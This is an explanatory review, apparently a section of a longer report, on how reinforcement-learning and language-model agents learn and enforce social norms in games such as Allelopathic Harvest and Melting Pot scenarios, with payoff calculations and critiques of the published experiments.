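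The signals are ratios, so they do not show how much an agent could lose. But a small difference in fines should be enough to make agents plant. In a field that is half red, with the rest split evenly, an agent eats about 8.6 berries per 1,000 steps, and each berry has an even chance of turning the agent grey. One planting therefore keeps the agent coloured for about 230 steps. If grey agents receive just one more fine per 1,000 steps than coloured ones, this protection is worth 2.3 points, or about 0.7 after discounting. The planter's share of the improved harvest is worth only a few hundredths of a point.

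By the same calculation, an agent that plants once every 230 steps looks much the same as one that plants all the time. The group punishes agents for looking idle, so an agent can avoid punishment with very little planting. This may be one reason the average monoculture fraction stayed so far below 1.

### Groups that settled on blue

In some runs the group converged on blue, which none of its members preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues say blue outcomes are clearly prevalent in their plots of the field's colours, but they give no count. Under the payoffs described earlier, switching to either red or green would help half the group and hurt nobody.

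The researchers attribute these runs to the bandwagon effect. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn that blue agents escape punishment, and the group settles on blue. The agents' berry preferences don't affect this, because each agent gets its pseudoreward for agreeing with the group's record. A visual bias might also have given blue a head start, as a bright colour did in Köster and colleagues' experiments.

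Once blue is far enough ahead, agents have a reason of their own to support it. In this version of the game, the benefit of one more site is proportional to the number of sites the colour already has, so an agent with taste ratio $t$ gains more by adding a site to the leading colour than to its favourite when

$$n_{\text{leading}} > t\, n_{\text{favourite}}$$

At $t = 2$, this happens once blue covers more than twice as many sites as red. If the other two colours cover equal numbers of sites, blue must cover more than half the field. After that, even an agent that prefers red should choose blue if it plants at all, whether or not anyone would zap it for choosing red.

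Each episode begins with equal numbers of the three colours, so blue has no lead, and an extra red site is worth twice as much as an extra blue one to an agent that prefers red. Yet in the blue runs, these agents plant blue again at the start of every episode. They may have learned that the others will soon plant blue, which would make planting red a waste, or that planting red gets them zapped. The penalty for being zapped seems the stronger reason, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the future harvest counts for little. The blue runs therefore hint that punishment can steer what agents plant, although nobody has tested this by removing punishment.

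Köster and colleagues placed their agents in a field that was already yellow, whereas the CNM groups had to produce the unpopular colour themselves. Vinitsky and colleagues also noticed slight drift late in training in fields with a lot of blue, and they suggest this may happen because no agent prefers blue.

### Clean Up with Startup Problem

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested CNM in a second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem. Agents eat apples worth 1 point each, and the apples grow back faster when the group has cleaned pollution. There are two types of pollution. If the agents clean both equally, no apples grow, so they have to agree on one type and get enough agents to clean it. Agents take on the colour of the pollution they last cleaned and turn grey after eating 21 apples without cleaning.

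The formula for apple growth in the appendix contradicts this description. It is

$$0.05\left(1 - 0.25\,(s_1 s_2)^{10}\right)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two types' shares of the remaining pollution. The product $s_1 s_2$ is never above 0.25, so the growth rate hardly changes whatever the agents clean. Dividing the product by 0.25 before raising it to the tenth power, in place of multiplying by 0.25 afterwards, would give no growth for equal shares and full growth when only one type is left. That is probably what the experimenters used.

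Over ten seeds, CNM groups chose one type of pollution more clearly than groups without CNM and collected more apples. Unlike in Allelopathic Harvest, they also zapped more. The pseudoreward was much larger relative to the reward for food, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, so the penalty for zapping an agent the classifier approved of equaled the reward from two apples.

The experimenters then changed one part of the agent at a time, again with ten seeds for each change. They used only Clean Up with Startup Problem for these tests because it has fewer agents and runs faster.

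| Change to the agent | Effect on the group's reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises sharply early in training, then quickly falls |
| The classifier learns only from zaps the agent itself observes | Better than without CNM, but not as good as with the public record |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.9 | Slightly lower than with the usual values, but still better than without CNM |

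Testing agents with private observations makes the design more realistic, since many groups have no complete record of who punished whom. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that these agents learned less well because they had fewer examples for each update.

With $\beta$ at 0.9, an agent can still gain reward overall by zapping a rival against its classifier's prediction, if doing so gets it one more apple. In Allelopathic Harvest this is always the case, because $\beta$ is only 0.4. The higher collective return there also suggests that CNM can work even when punishing the wrong agent sometimes increases an agent's reward.

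The fall in reward without freezing matters most for the question of persistence. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two explanations and do not decide between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, which would let the suppressed behaviour return. The other is that agents still sometimes zap at random after most of the group has begun to cooperate. These zaps mostly hit cooperators, so the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. Equal weighting would make this worse, because the classifier picks out whatever gets zapped more than average, even when zaps have become rare and meaningless.

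In this game, the norm did not last when agents kept relearning it from their own behaviour, but it did when the experimenters fixed the classification at a moment when it was working well. The published rewards give no agent a preferred type of pollution, so nobody loses from the convention. The result may therefore not carry over to groups divided between red and green.

### What holds the convention in place

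In Allelopathic Harvest, CNM groups that had reached a clear convention mostly kept it. Vinitsky and colleagues plotted the field's colours over the last 250 million steps of training and found little change in these groups. This whole period came after the freeze, whichever of the two dates was used, and agents still received a reward of 0.2 for zapping whatever their classifiers had learned to flag.

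If a group settled on blue, for instance, and its classifiers learned to flag red agents, punishing an agent that planted red would earn pseudoreward for the rest of training. Even if all sixteen agents wanted to leave blue, they could not update this classification. They could only stop punishing red agents, and each would lose some pseudoreward by doing so. Some of the norm's stability therefore comes from the design.

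Freezing the classifiers does not guarantee stability, however. In one run, the group fell back completely into free-riding late in training.

CNM would suit a removal test, in which an experimenter removes punishment from one copy of a trained group and lets both copies keep learning. This would only require setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero in that copy, which leaves the beam in place. Vinitsky and colleagues do not report such a test. Their comparison groups never had the pseudoreward, so the comparison shows what CNM adds to a group's chances of reaching a convention, but not what happens if a group later loses the pseudoreward.

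The payoffs suggest that the effect of removing the reward for zapping idlers would depend on the starting field. If each episode began with equal amounts of the three colours, agents would probably plant less, and the monoculture fraction would drop towards that of the comparison groups. If each episode began with an all-blue field, agents would probably leave it alone, because replanting single sites lowers their own reward.

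Some theories of norms leave out punishment. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) treats a norm as a pair of policies, one it prescribes to a player and one it leads the player to expect from the opponent. A norm is rational if the prescribed policy is the player's best choice given that expectation. By this standard, a complete blue field could support a norm without zapping, but a rule that everyone should help replant a mixed field could not be rational without it, because each agent would do better to let the others work.

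### Unfair norms

Vinitsky and colleagues write that in some games CNM might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that they cannot fully explain how it selects and stabilises an equilibrium. They consider the potential to select bad norms "a feature not a bug" for modelling human societies, because real norms are often unfair. For engineering, they warn that enforcement takes effort and that a norm is not always worth having.

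Averaging rewards over many runs of Allelopathic Harvest could hide this kind of unfairness. The two camps are equally large, so red and green should win about equally often, and their average rewards would look the same even if the losers in every run did badly. To detect it, experimenters would have to compare winners with losers within each run.

*Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* studies such differences directly. In its game, agents with different production skills make and trade goods, and they earn a reward only if others can predict what they will do. Stronger norms raised the majority's average reward but systematically disadvantaged agents with certain specialisations. CNM agents could produce the same pattern, since their collective return would also rise in that case.

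### Attempts to build on the model

*Meltingpot initial trials*, a published attempt to rebuild CNM, remains unfinished. It replaces the original learning algorithm with PPO, a more common one, and leaves out an additional training objective that the original agents used. It lists runs with the classifier in Allelopathic Harvest but does not discuss their results, so it neither supports nor undermines the original findings.

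In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm from sanctions. They placed a newcomer in simulated cafés, shops and similar places where every agent had to follow the same hidden rule. They wrote 50 arbitrary rules, such as a ban on entering a marked zone or a requirement to queue in a zigzag. A red cross, visible to everyone, appeared on any agent that broke the rule. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer had to complete errands without a single violation.

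Claude Opus 5, the best language model tested, managed this in 55.3 per cent of episodes on the layout where it had learned the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44 per cent of episodes, but in 90.7 per cent when the experimenters told it the rule. Working out the rule was therefore the main difficulty. Ordinary reinforcement learners trained for a million steps on each rule succeeded in at most 12.7 per cent of episodes.

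The language models learned mostly from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed for 56 steps that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. During that time it saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, and it dropped the belief only after its own move brought a sanction.

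CNM makes much more use of other agents' experience. Its classifier learns from every agent's encounters, and each update includes 32 opportunities to zap that passed without a zap for every one that ended in a zap. But CNM needs millions of steps and a visible cue such as colour, whereas a language model in Li and colleagues' test has 200 steps to form an explicit belief about the rule.

Scripts control the other agents in that test, so the community's rule never changes. The newcomer only has to discover an existing norm, whereas CNM agents learn their norm from the same zaps that create it.

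## Rules that agents can read or infer

An agent that can learn a rule only by being punished has to break the rule first. In *Altared Environments* (2024), Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues tried displaying the rule. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that work out the rules in a world without punishment by watching others follow them.

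### An altar in the berry field

Trivedi and colleagues added an *altar* to Allelopathic Harvest, a 3-by-3-cell square in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour. An agent reads the altar by stepping onto it. The agent's observations include a memory slot that starts empty and then holds the displayed colour, so the agent still has the rule after it leaves.

An agent loses no points for reading the altar, but walking there takes time. An agent earns about 10 points per 1,000 steps in an untouched field, according to the earlier payoff calculation, so a 30-step detour reduces its earnings by about 0.3 points.

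Eight of the sixteen agents prefer red berries and eight prefer green. The experimenters set the altar to display red and never changed it, so the agents that prefer green live under a rule that favours the other eight.

Agents change colour as in Vinitsky and colleagues' version. Under the red rule, a shooter loses 10 points for each hit and gains 20 if the target is any colour other than red, which includes grey agents that have not planted lately. As in the experiments with taboo berries, the environment rewards enforcers, but here the agents disagree about which rule would be best.

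| Condition | Shooter, if the target is red | Shooter, if it is not | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Hidden red rule | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Red rule shown on the altar | −10 | +10 | −10 |

Under the hidden rule, agents have to learn from their own gains and losses which targets earn them a reward. With the altar, the gains and losses are the same, but agents can also read the colour.

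Each hit gives the shooter a reward worth ten ordinary berries, whichever color it prefers. An agent that prefers green therefore benefits from zapping another that has planted green.

### What the comparison found

Trivedi and colleagues trained sixteen independent learners in each condition and looked at the field halfway through an episode of 2,000 steps.

| | No rule | Hidden rule | Altar |
|---|---|---|---|
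| Field at mid-episode | No leading colour | Over 95% one colour | Over 95% one colour |
| Agents that idle or plant another colour | Agents do not agree on a colour | Several | Fewer |
| Correct punishment during training | Does not apply | Dies away | Increases |
| Group's return | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

These groups came much closer to a single colour than those in the earlier experiments, which stopped at a little over half the field. So the free-rider problem need not stop a group halfway if the reward for punishing idlers is large enough. Agents that preferred green must have largely cooperated, or at least not undone the others' planting.

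The altar's advantage over the hidden rule is less certain. Trivedi and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each condition, and they plot the returns without giving numerical values or a statistical test. The altar group was ahead throughout training, but if they ran each condition only once, this could be luck.

It is also unclear what the agents could have learned from the altar. Since it displayed red in every episode, a trained agent's memory slot could only be empty or hold red. An agent that had learned to fire at anything not red could do equally well without visiting the altar. Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that seeing the colour helps agents connect it with the rewards early in training. Repeating the experiment with a meaningless picture on the altar would show whether the colour matters or whether agents benefit in some other way, such as by using the altar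 as a landmark.

The payments suggest why agents under the hidden rule stopped punishing. If a share $p$ of an agent's hits land on targets that are not red, an average hit earns

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Early in training, when few agents plant red, an agent profits from firing at anyone. Once most of its neighbours are red, indiscriminate fire loses points, and an agent that has not learned to tell colours apart does best to stop. The altar may have helped agents learn to discriminate before that point.

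In the hidden-rule group, red still covered over 95 per cent of the field after punishment had largely died away. But the experimenters never withdrew the reward for punishing, so dissenters still risked a penalty, and some agents were idling or planting other colours. The result therefore doesn't show that the convention no longer needed enforcement. With more training, the group might have drifted away from red, or its agents might have begun to punish again.

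### Returns for the agents that prefer green

Trivedi and colleagues report returns only for the whole group. Their curves include berries and the points that targets lose, but not the points that shooters gain or lose. So, as with CNM, a higher total does not show how the agents that prefer green fared.

Under the ripening rule from Vinitsky and colleagues' version, and assuming that agents share the berries equally, an agent that prefers green would earn roughly 21 points per 1,000 steps from berries in a field that is 95 per cent red, and one that prefers red would earn roughly 42. Either would earn about 10 in an untouched field. One fine per 1,000 steps would cancel nearly all of the green-preferring agent's gain over the untouched field. Correct punishment increased during training with the altar, so some agents were still being fined, and those that prefer green have more reason to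 plant the wrong colour. They could make up their losses by fining others, but checking whether they did would require separate data for each taste on berries, fines and earnings from punishment.

*Altared Environments* may use a different ripening rule from Vinitsky and colleagues. It describes berries as ripening at a speed proportional to the share of the most common colour. If this applies to berries of every colour, a few green plants in a red field ripen almost as fast as the red ones. When 5 per cent of an all-red field turns green, an agent that prefers green would then lose only 0.25 per cent of its berry reward, compared with about 9 per cent under Vinitsky and colleagues' rule. The all-red convention would be much easier to break and would depend more on punishment.

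### A rule that changes during play

An altar is more useful when its content changes. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, a conference tutorial by Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2024), presented a follow-up experiment in Commons Harvest. Seven agents gather apples from six patches, two in each of three coloured zones. The apples regrow as in Perolat and colleagues' game.

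At any time, agents may harvest in only one zone. The environment picks it at random, with fuller zones more likely to be picked, and picks again when the zone's apples fall below a threshold. If all the zones are badly depleted, the altar displays a yellow fire, which means nobody may harvest. Punishing is rewarded as in the berry field, and a hit also removes the target for 25 steps.

Agents with an altar got significantly higher returns and depleted the patches less than agents that had the same rule but no altar. They also punished more accurately and learned to keep visiting the altar. These results are better evidence that agents use what the altar displays, because an agent relying on an old rule soon punishes the wrong neighbours and loses 10 points each time.

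In the experiment with a changing rule, every apple is worth 1 point to every agent, so no agent has a lasting reason to want a different rule, though one may happen to stand far from the open zone. The experiment with conflicting tastes kept its rule fixed. Nobody has reported what happens when agents have conflicting tastes and the rule changes, for example when an altar switches from red to green and puts the agents that the old rule favored at a disadvantage.

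In both altar experiments, the rewards always match the display, but in real groups people can announce rules that nobody enforces. *Normative Modules* tested this situation with language-model agents and one or more chieftains who declare which fruit to harvest. In one experiment, the other agents ignored the only chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed him. In another, there were several chieftains, and the other agents all followed the same one. An agent with a component for working out which chieftain had authority generally followed the right one more often than an agent without it.

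How much an announcement helps depends on the kind of rule. In Li and colleagues' test of newcomers, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its errands without a violation in 69.4 per cent of episodes when it had to infer a rule about where agents may go, and in all of them when the experimenters told it the rule. For rules about how to queue, it did so in 20.8 per cent of episodes when it had to infer the rule and 91.7 per cent when told. A queueing rule depends on the relative positions of several agents, so a newcomer can describe a violation in many different ways.

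### Inferring a rule from obedience

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents infer rules from how others behave, without an altar to read or sanctions to learn from. They assume that the group shares some set of rules and that most members follow them while pursuing their own interests. If others repeatedly pass up something they would be expected to want, the agents infer that a rule may be the reason.

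The world combines several Melting Pot games. Agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and an appearance that shows its role, such as cleaner or farmer. The rules are either prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, or obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

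An agent learns as follows:

1. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules and a probability for each.
2. It watches what another agent does in a given situation.
3. For each rule, it works out by planning how likely that action would be if the other agent knew and followed the rule, and how likely otherwise.
4. It raises the probability of rules that make the action more likely and lowers that of the others.

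Step 3 assumes that agents usually choose actions with higher value but sometimes do not. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the agent that takes it, including any internal cost of breaking a rule, its probability is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

Step 4 is Bayes' rule. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent updates each rule separately, as if it were the only one.

Suppose an agent stands beside an apple and can pick it, which is worth 1, or walk past, which is worth 0. Without a rule against picking, it walks past with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. If there is a rule and breaking it carries an internal penalty of 2, picking is worth −1 and the agent walks past with probability 0.73. Walking past is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the rule exists.

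An observer that starts by giving the rule a 5 per cent chance raises that estimate to 13 per cent after seeing one agent walk past the apple. The estimate reaches 51 per cent after three such observations and just over 95 per cent after six, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a rule as learned. If the next agent picks the apple, the estimate falls to 89 per cent.

The observer learns a lot here only because the apple was tempting. If picking it were worth −2 without a rule, perhaps because it was far away, the agent would walk past 88 per cent of the time anyway and 98 per cent with the rule, so the observer would learn very little from seeing it walk past.

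Conflicting preferences make rules harder to infer. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that prefers green but plants red is good evidence of a rule to plant red, while one that prefers red might be planting it for its own benefit. But agents cannot see one another's preferences. An observer that assumed everybody liked all colours equally could mistake a large group's preference for a rule, and might then follow that supposed rule against its own interest.

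### Too many rules

In the first test, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated each condition 13 times. The learner acquired most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from sanctions without a model need millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors the learner, because it started with a list of candidate rules and a way to plan, and the other agents had neither.

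The learner also inferred many rules that did not exist. By the end, it had found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it was confident about were real. With five real rules, that means roughly four of the thirteen rules it was confident about were correct. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, such as a lower and a higher limit on dirt in the river. Others came from coincidence. The river never got more than 55 per cent dirty because agents kept cleaning it, so the learner inferred that moving about was forbidden above that level.

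Sanctions can help a learner distinguish a rule from a habit that other agents happen to share. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules.

But the language models learned almost nothing from examples of obedience, the only evidence that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners have. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), watching others being sanctioned puts a newcomer under pressure to conform, even if nobody sanctions the newcomer. The people who took Li and colleagues' test said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

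### Rules that outlive the agents

Without punishment, a rule lasts only if new agents learn it before the old ones leave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents of staggered ages, two in each role. Three knew the rules at the start. When an agent died, a new one took over its role. The new agent initially gave each rule only a 5 per cent chance of being in force.

| | Prohibitions | Obligations |
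|---|---|---|
| Example | Do not eat too many apples | Clean the river if you are a cleaner |
| Agents a newcomer can learn from | All five others | The one other agent in its role |
| Result | Survived even with lives of 50 steps | Forgotten by the group, even with lives of 600 steps |

The disappearance of obligations surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, because learners in the first test had picked up most of them within 300 steps. They suggest that the way agents act on uncertain beliefs may be partly responsible. Every 10 steps, each agent randomly draws which rules to follow, and a rule it considers 80 per cent likely is drawn 80 per cent of the time. To follow a prohibition, the agent only has to avoid the forbidden action until the next draw. But if a cleaner needs 20 steps to reach and clean the river, it must draw that duty twice in a row, which happens only 64 per cent of the time.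 If it draws the duty the first time but not the second, it gives up halfway, and observers see no cleaning. Their belief in the duty falls, so agents draw it less often and clean even less.

This matters for Allelopathic Harvest, where a rule to leave a red field alone is a prohibition and a rule to help replant a mixed field is an obligation. Given the earlier payoffs, agents also have more reason to shirk the obligation. In a group with changing membership, the obligation would therefore have two disadvantages, unless agents punished those that neglected it.

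Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran groups of three agents with no established rules. The agents tried out rules they thought possible, watched one another do so, and came to agree on some of them. Many of the agreed rules were pointless. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the internal penalty for breaking a rule, which can stabilise inefficient or even harmful rules.

### Agents built to comply

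The internal cost also limits what these experiments can show about losers. An agent maximises its ordinary reward minus the expected cost of breaking rules:

$$R' = R - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu)\, C(\nu)\, v_\nu$$

Here $P(\nu)$ is how strongly the agent believes in rule $\nu$, $C(\nu)$ is the internal cost of breaking it, and $v_\nu$ is 1 if the agent breaks it and 0 if not. In this simple form, the agent treats each rule separately. The designer sets $C$. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a high enough $C$ guarantees that a set of rules is stable once agents believe in it strongly enough.

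The Bob who prefers to stay at home whatever Ann does will go out only if something takes more than 0.5 off the value of his evening there. If $C$ is above 0.5 and he is certain that there is a rule to go to Bach, he goes without anyone having to fine him, even though he would be better off if the rule did not exist. He obeys because the designer set $C$ above 0.5, so his obedience is no evidence about whether an agent in his position would find its own reason to obey.

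Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan study how agents learn the content of rules and leave open what motivates agents to follow them. They consider motivation less pressing for machines because designers can often build in a motivation to comply. This helps when one designer builds all the agents. They write that when nobody controls the other agents' motives, sanctions become important both as evidence that a rule exists and as a reason to follow it.

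Cleaners and farmers are somewhat disadvantaged, since they have duties that other agents do not. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan measure welfare by the total reward of all agents. The rules raised that total and kept more of the apple fields alive, but this leaves open whether the cleaners themselves were better off.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes *normative competence* (the ability to predict and avoid sanctions) from *normative compliance* (following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished). Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build compliance into their agents. The agents in the berry field have no built-in inclination to comply and at best become competent.

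Researchers could test the losers' motives by setting $C$ to zero for them alone. In the apple example, an agent with $C$ at zero walks past an apple 27 per cent of the time, and an agent with the original $C$ does so 73 per cent of the time. If half the group were of each kind, a newcomer would see agents walk past half the apples and pick the other half. This evidence would cancel out on average, so the newcomer's belief in the rule would tend to stay near 5 per cent. A large enough group of unwilling losers could therefore keep a rule from reaching the next generation by ignoring it, if nobody punished them.

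### Recent work and conflicting preferences

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 of agents that learn norms give the agents conflicting preferences about the norm itself. The scripted residents in Li and colleagues' test cannot resist their rule. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies language-model agents that share a common resource. The usual conflict in that setting is between taking more for oneself and preserving the resource, and it can arise even if all the agents want the same rule.

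Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, come closer. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing. Both start with 50 points and lose some for changing speed, and whoever passes first gets 50 more. If they collide, both lose their points and receive a penalty, 100 for the vehicle and 150 for the pedestrian. As in the concert game, both players want to avoid a clash but disagree about the best way to avoid it.

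Yang and colleagues studied 3,456 encounters between people and found three features of the successful ones: the outcome became predictable early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the advantage in position and speed went first. They then built these principles into AI players. In live play with people, the resulting model's total score was nearly four times that of the baseline strategy and 43 per cent above that of pairs of people.

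One player yields without the other having to punish it, because yielding is better for it than a collision. The vehicle was more likely to go first even from equal starting positions, which fits its smaller penalty in a crash. The convention therefore favours the side that loses less when coordination fails. The pedestrian does relatively worse, but giving way is its best response. A total score does not show how the two sides divide the gain.

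## How agents fare among strangers who prefer another convention

In most of these experiments, the agents that share a field have trained together, so they have had millions of steps to adjust to one another's habits, which a newcomer has not. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) test how trained agents cope with partners they have never met. Their example is a manufacturer of self-driving cars, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority.

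### How Melting Pot tests agents

Each test, called a *scenario*, combines a *substrate* (a game with its map, rules and rewards) with a *background population* of agents that the researchers trained beforehand. The agents under evaluation are called *focal* agents. Their designers may train them in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background agents. The networks on both sides stay fixed during the test, so no agent learns.

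Researchers make background agents by deciding what behaviour a scenario needs, training agents to produce it, and watching the candidates for 10 to 30 episodes before accepting them. For Allelopathic Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues selected ordinary reinforcement learners that had a stronger tendency to plant a particular colour.

The main measure is the *focal per-capita return*. If there are $m$ focal agents and agent $i$ earns $R_i$ over an episode, it is

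$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i$$

averaged over many episodes. The background agents' rewards do not count. To compare games with different rewards, researchers rescale the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R} - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{best}} - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}$$

The worst agent is usually one that acts at random. The best is usually an *exploiter*, a self-interested learner that, unlike the focal agents, trains directly in the test scenario. If the random agent earns 10, the exploiter 50 and the focal agents 40, the focal agents score 0.75.

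A random agent that does very badly can inflate every other agent's score. In a game called Coins, random agents did so poorly that all the trained agents got high scores, although none had learned to cooperate. The 10-point fine could have a similar effect in the berry field if random agents often get hit twice.

Agents that do well in training can still do badly among strangers. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. In their version of the Bach and Stravinsky game, two kinds of these agents did about as well in training as their self-interested counterparts, but among strangers they scored closer to random. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so uncooperative ones could exploit them.

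### Three scenarios in the berry field

The 2021 version of Melting Pot could not test how agents respond to a convention they dislike, because its detailed rules give every agent 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. Its overview, however, describes agents with different tastes. Agapiou and colleagues later split the agents into those that prefer red and those that prefer green, and published three scenarios.

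| Scenario | Focal agents | Background agents | Behaviour the designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 visitors that prefer red | 12 residents that plant green | Accept green as the most common colour |
| 1 | 4 visitors that prefer red | 12 residents that plant red | Go along with red |
| 2 | 14 residents, most preferring red and some green | 2 visitors that plant red or green | Keep to one colour, and punish the visitors if they plant too much of another |

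Agapiou and colleagues chose the background agents for what they plant, and these descriptions do not include the agents' preferences. Some of the twelve green planters might therefore prefer red.

To show that they adapted, the same visitors would have to go along with green in scenario 0 and with red in scenario 1. A good score in scenario 0 alone is not enough, because a population that happened to settle on green during its own training could do well there without changing its behavior. Köster and colleagues' agents kept to one convention whoever was present, so they would probably adapt badly.

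### What a visitor gains by giving way

The figures below use the rules to estimate what the four visitors in scenario 0 can earn. They are this report's own calculations and assume a field that has already settled, equal sharing, no fines, and berries eaten as soon as they ripen. If the visitors resist, the figures also assume that each colour's share of the field matches its share of the planters.

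| What the visitors do | Field | Reward per 1,000 steps, visitor that prefers red | Reward per 1,000 steps, resident that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep planting red | Three quarters green, one quarter red | 26 | 45 |
| Help to plant green | All green | 38 | 76 |
| Plant nothing | All green, a little later | 38 | 76 |
| Turn the whole field red | All red | 76 | 38 |

Visitors that keep planting red earn about a third less than visitors that give way. Giving way is worthwhile for them even without punishment, provided they cannot take over the field.

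But the visitors can give way without helping. At the start of an episode, 232 of the 348 plants are red or blue. Twelve residents can replant them all green with about 19 plantings each, or about 15 each if the visitors join in. The visitors' help therefore turns the field green only slightly sooner, and they can eat while the residents plant. A high score in this scenario could come from either joining the convention or free-riding on it.

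The visitors might also try to overturn the residents' convention by force. An agent can fire its beam again after waiting four steps, and a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. An agent that never missed could therefore keep about five others frozen, and four such agents could in principle stop all twelve residents. Real agents also have to find their targets and spend time eating, but a small, aggressive group could still have more influence than its size would suggest. If the group succeeded, it would score higher than if it had accepted green.

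### The published baselines

Agapiou and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, training each agent for a billion steps, with three training runs per game. Averaged over all the games, the simplest algorithm, an actor-critic learner called ACB, did best. V-MPO, a more elaborate general-purpose algorithm, came second, and OPRE, designed specifically for games with several agents, came third. Versions that shared rewards within the group did worse overall than self-interested ones, although they did better in some games.

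Agapiou and colleagues report that all the baselines failed among strangers in some games, but Allelopathic Harvest is not one of them. It is also not on their list of games where the exploiter did no better than a random agent, so the upper end of the scale is probably meaningful here. They discuss the baselines' scores in this game but not their behaviour, such as whether any joined a convention it disliked, resisted it or left the planting to others.

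An exploiter in scenario 0 has spent up to a billion steps learning to respond to green planters that never change. Whether it plants green, plants nothing or zaps them would indicate which response brings the most reward under the actual rules, without the table's simplifications. Researchers would only need to record the colours it plants and the agents it zaps.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public contest that used Allelopathic Harvest as one of four games. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios, including the three above. For the final ranking, 23 teams each chose up to three entries, which the organisers ran for many episodes in 51 unseen scenarios. A score above 1 meant that an entry had beaten the best earlier baseline.

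Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1 across the four games combined. The winning team used no training. Its developers wrote the agents' behaviour rules by hand for each game and improved them by watching the agents play. The organisers suggest that this worked because the games' own rules were easy to understand, and that trained agents might have had an advantage in more complicated games.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how five of the leading teams approached the berry field.

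| Team | Method | Planting | Use of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (winner) | Hand-written rules | Red | Zap any green agent in range |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Red | Zap green or blue agents, but not if a red or grey one might be hit |
| Tess-v1 | Learning with pseudorewards | Red | Rewarded for removing agents that plant other colours |
| MeltingTeam | Learning with pseudorewards | Red | No reward for zapping, a penalty of 2 for being zapped |
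| rookie | Learning combined with hand-written strategies | Blue, once the field is uniform | Spare agents that look blue |

Four of the five policies plant red whatever the residents are doing. Marlshmallows also submitted a version that preferred green, but it too fixed the colour in advance. MeltingTeam considered rewarding its agents for planting whichever colour was ahead, which would have been closer to adaptation, but ran out of time.

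The public scenarios made red an obvious choice, because all the focal agents prefer red in two of them and most do in the third. Only scenario 0 gives a team a reason to accept another colour, though a team might still hope to push the residents there towards red. The organisers later said that the unseen scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had expected.

The scoring also gives a designer a reason to overrule the minority. If ten of fourteen focal agents prefer red, the other four prefer green, and all eat the same number of berries, their average reward is a third higher in an all-red field than in an all-green one. The score does not show the loss to the agents that prefer green, because it averages over all the focal agents.

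In monkey_king's entry, agents that prefer green berries follow the convention of planting red, but walk towards ripe green berries first when they eat. They plant red without the threat of punishment because the rules give them no choice of colour. As with Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's built-in penalties, their obedience is not evidence that a self-interested agent would comply.

Under the same team's rules for the beam, agents zap neighbours that have planted green or blue but spare grey ones. This puts pressure on supporters of a rival colour but not on free-riders.

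### Enforcers that forgot how to punish

Tess-v1 gave its learners 1 point for eating any berry, 1 for turning a plant red and 1 for removing ("zapping") an agent that planted another colour. They lost 1 point for planting another colour and 0.1 for zapping an agent that planted red. The learners came to overvalue zapping, so the team reduced its reward to 0.5 and raised the reward for eating to 1.25.

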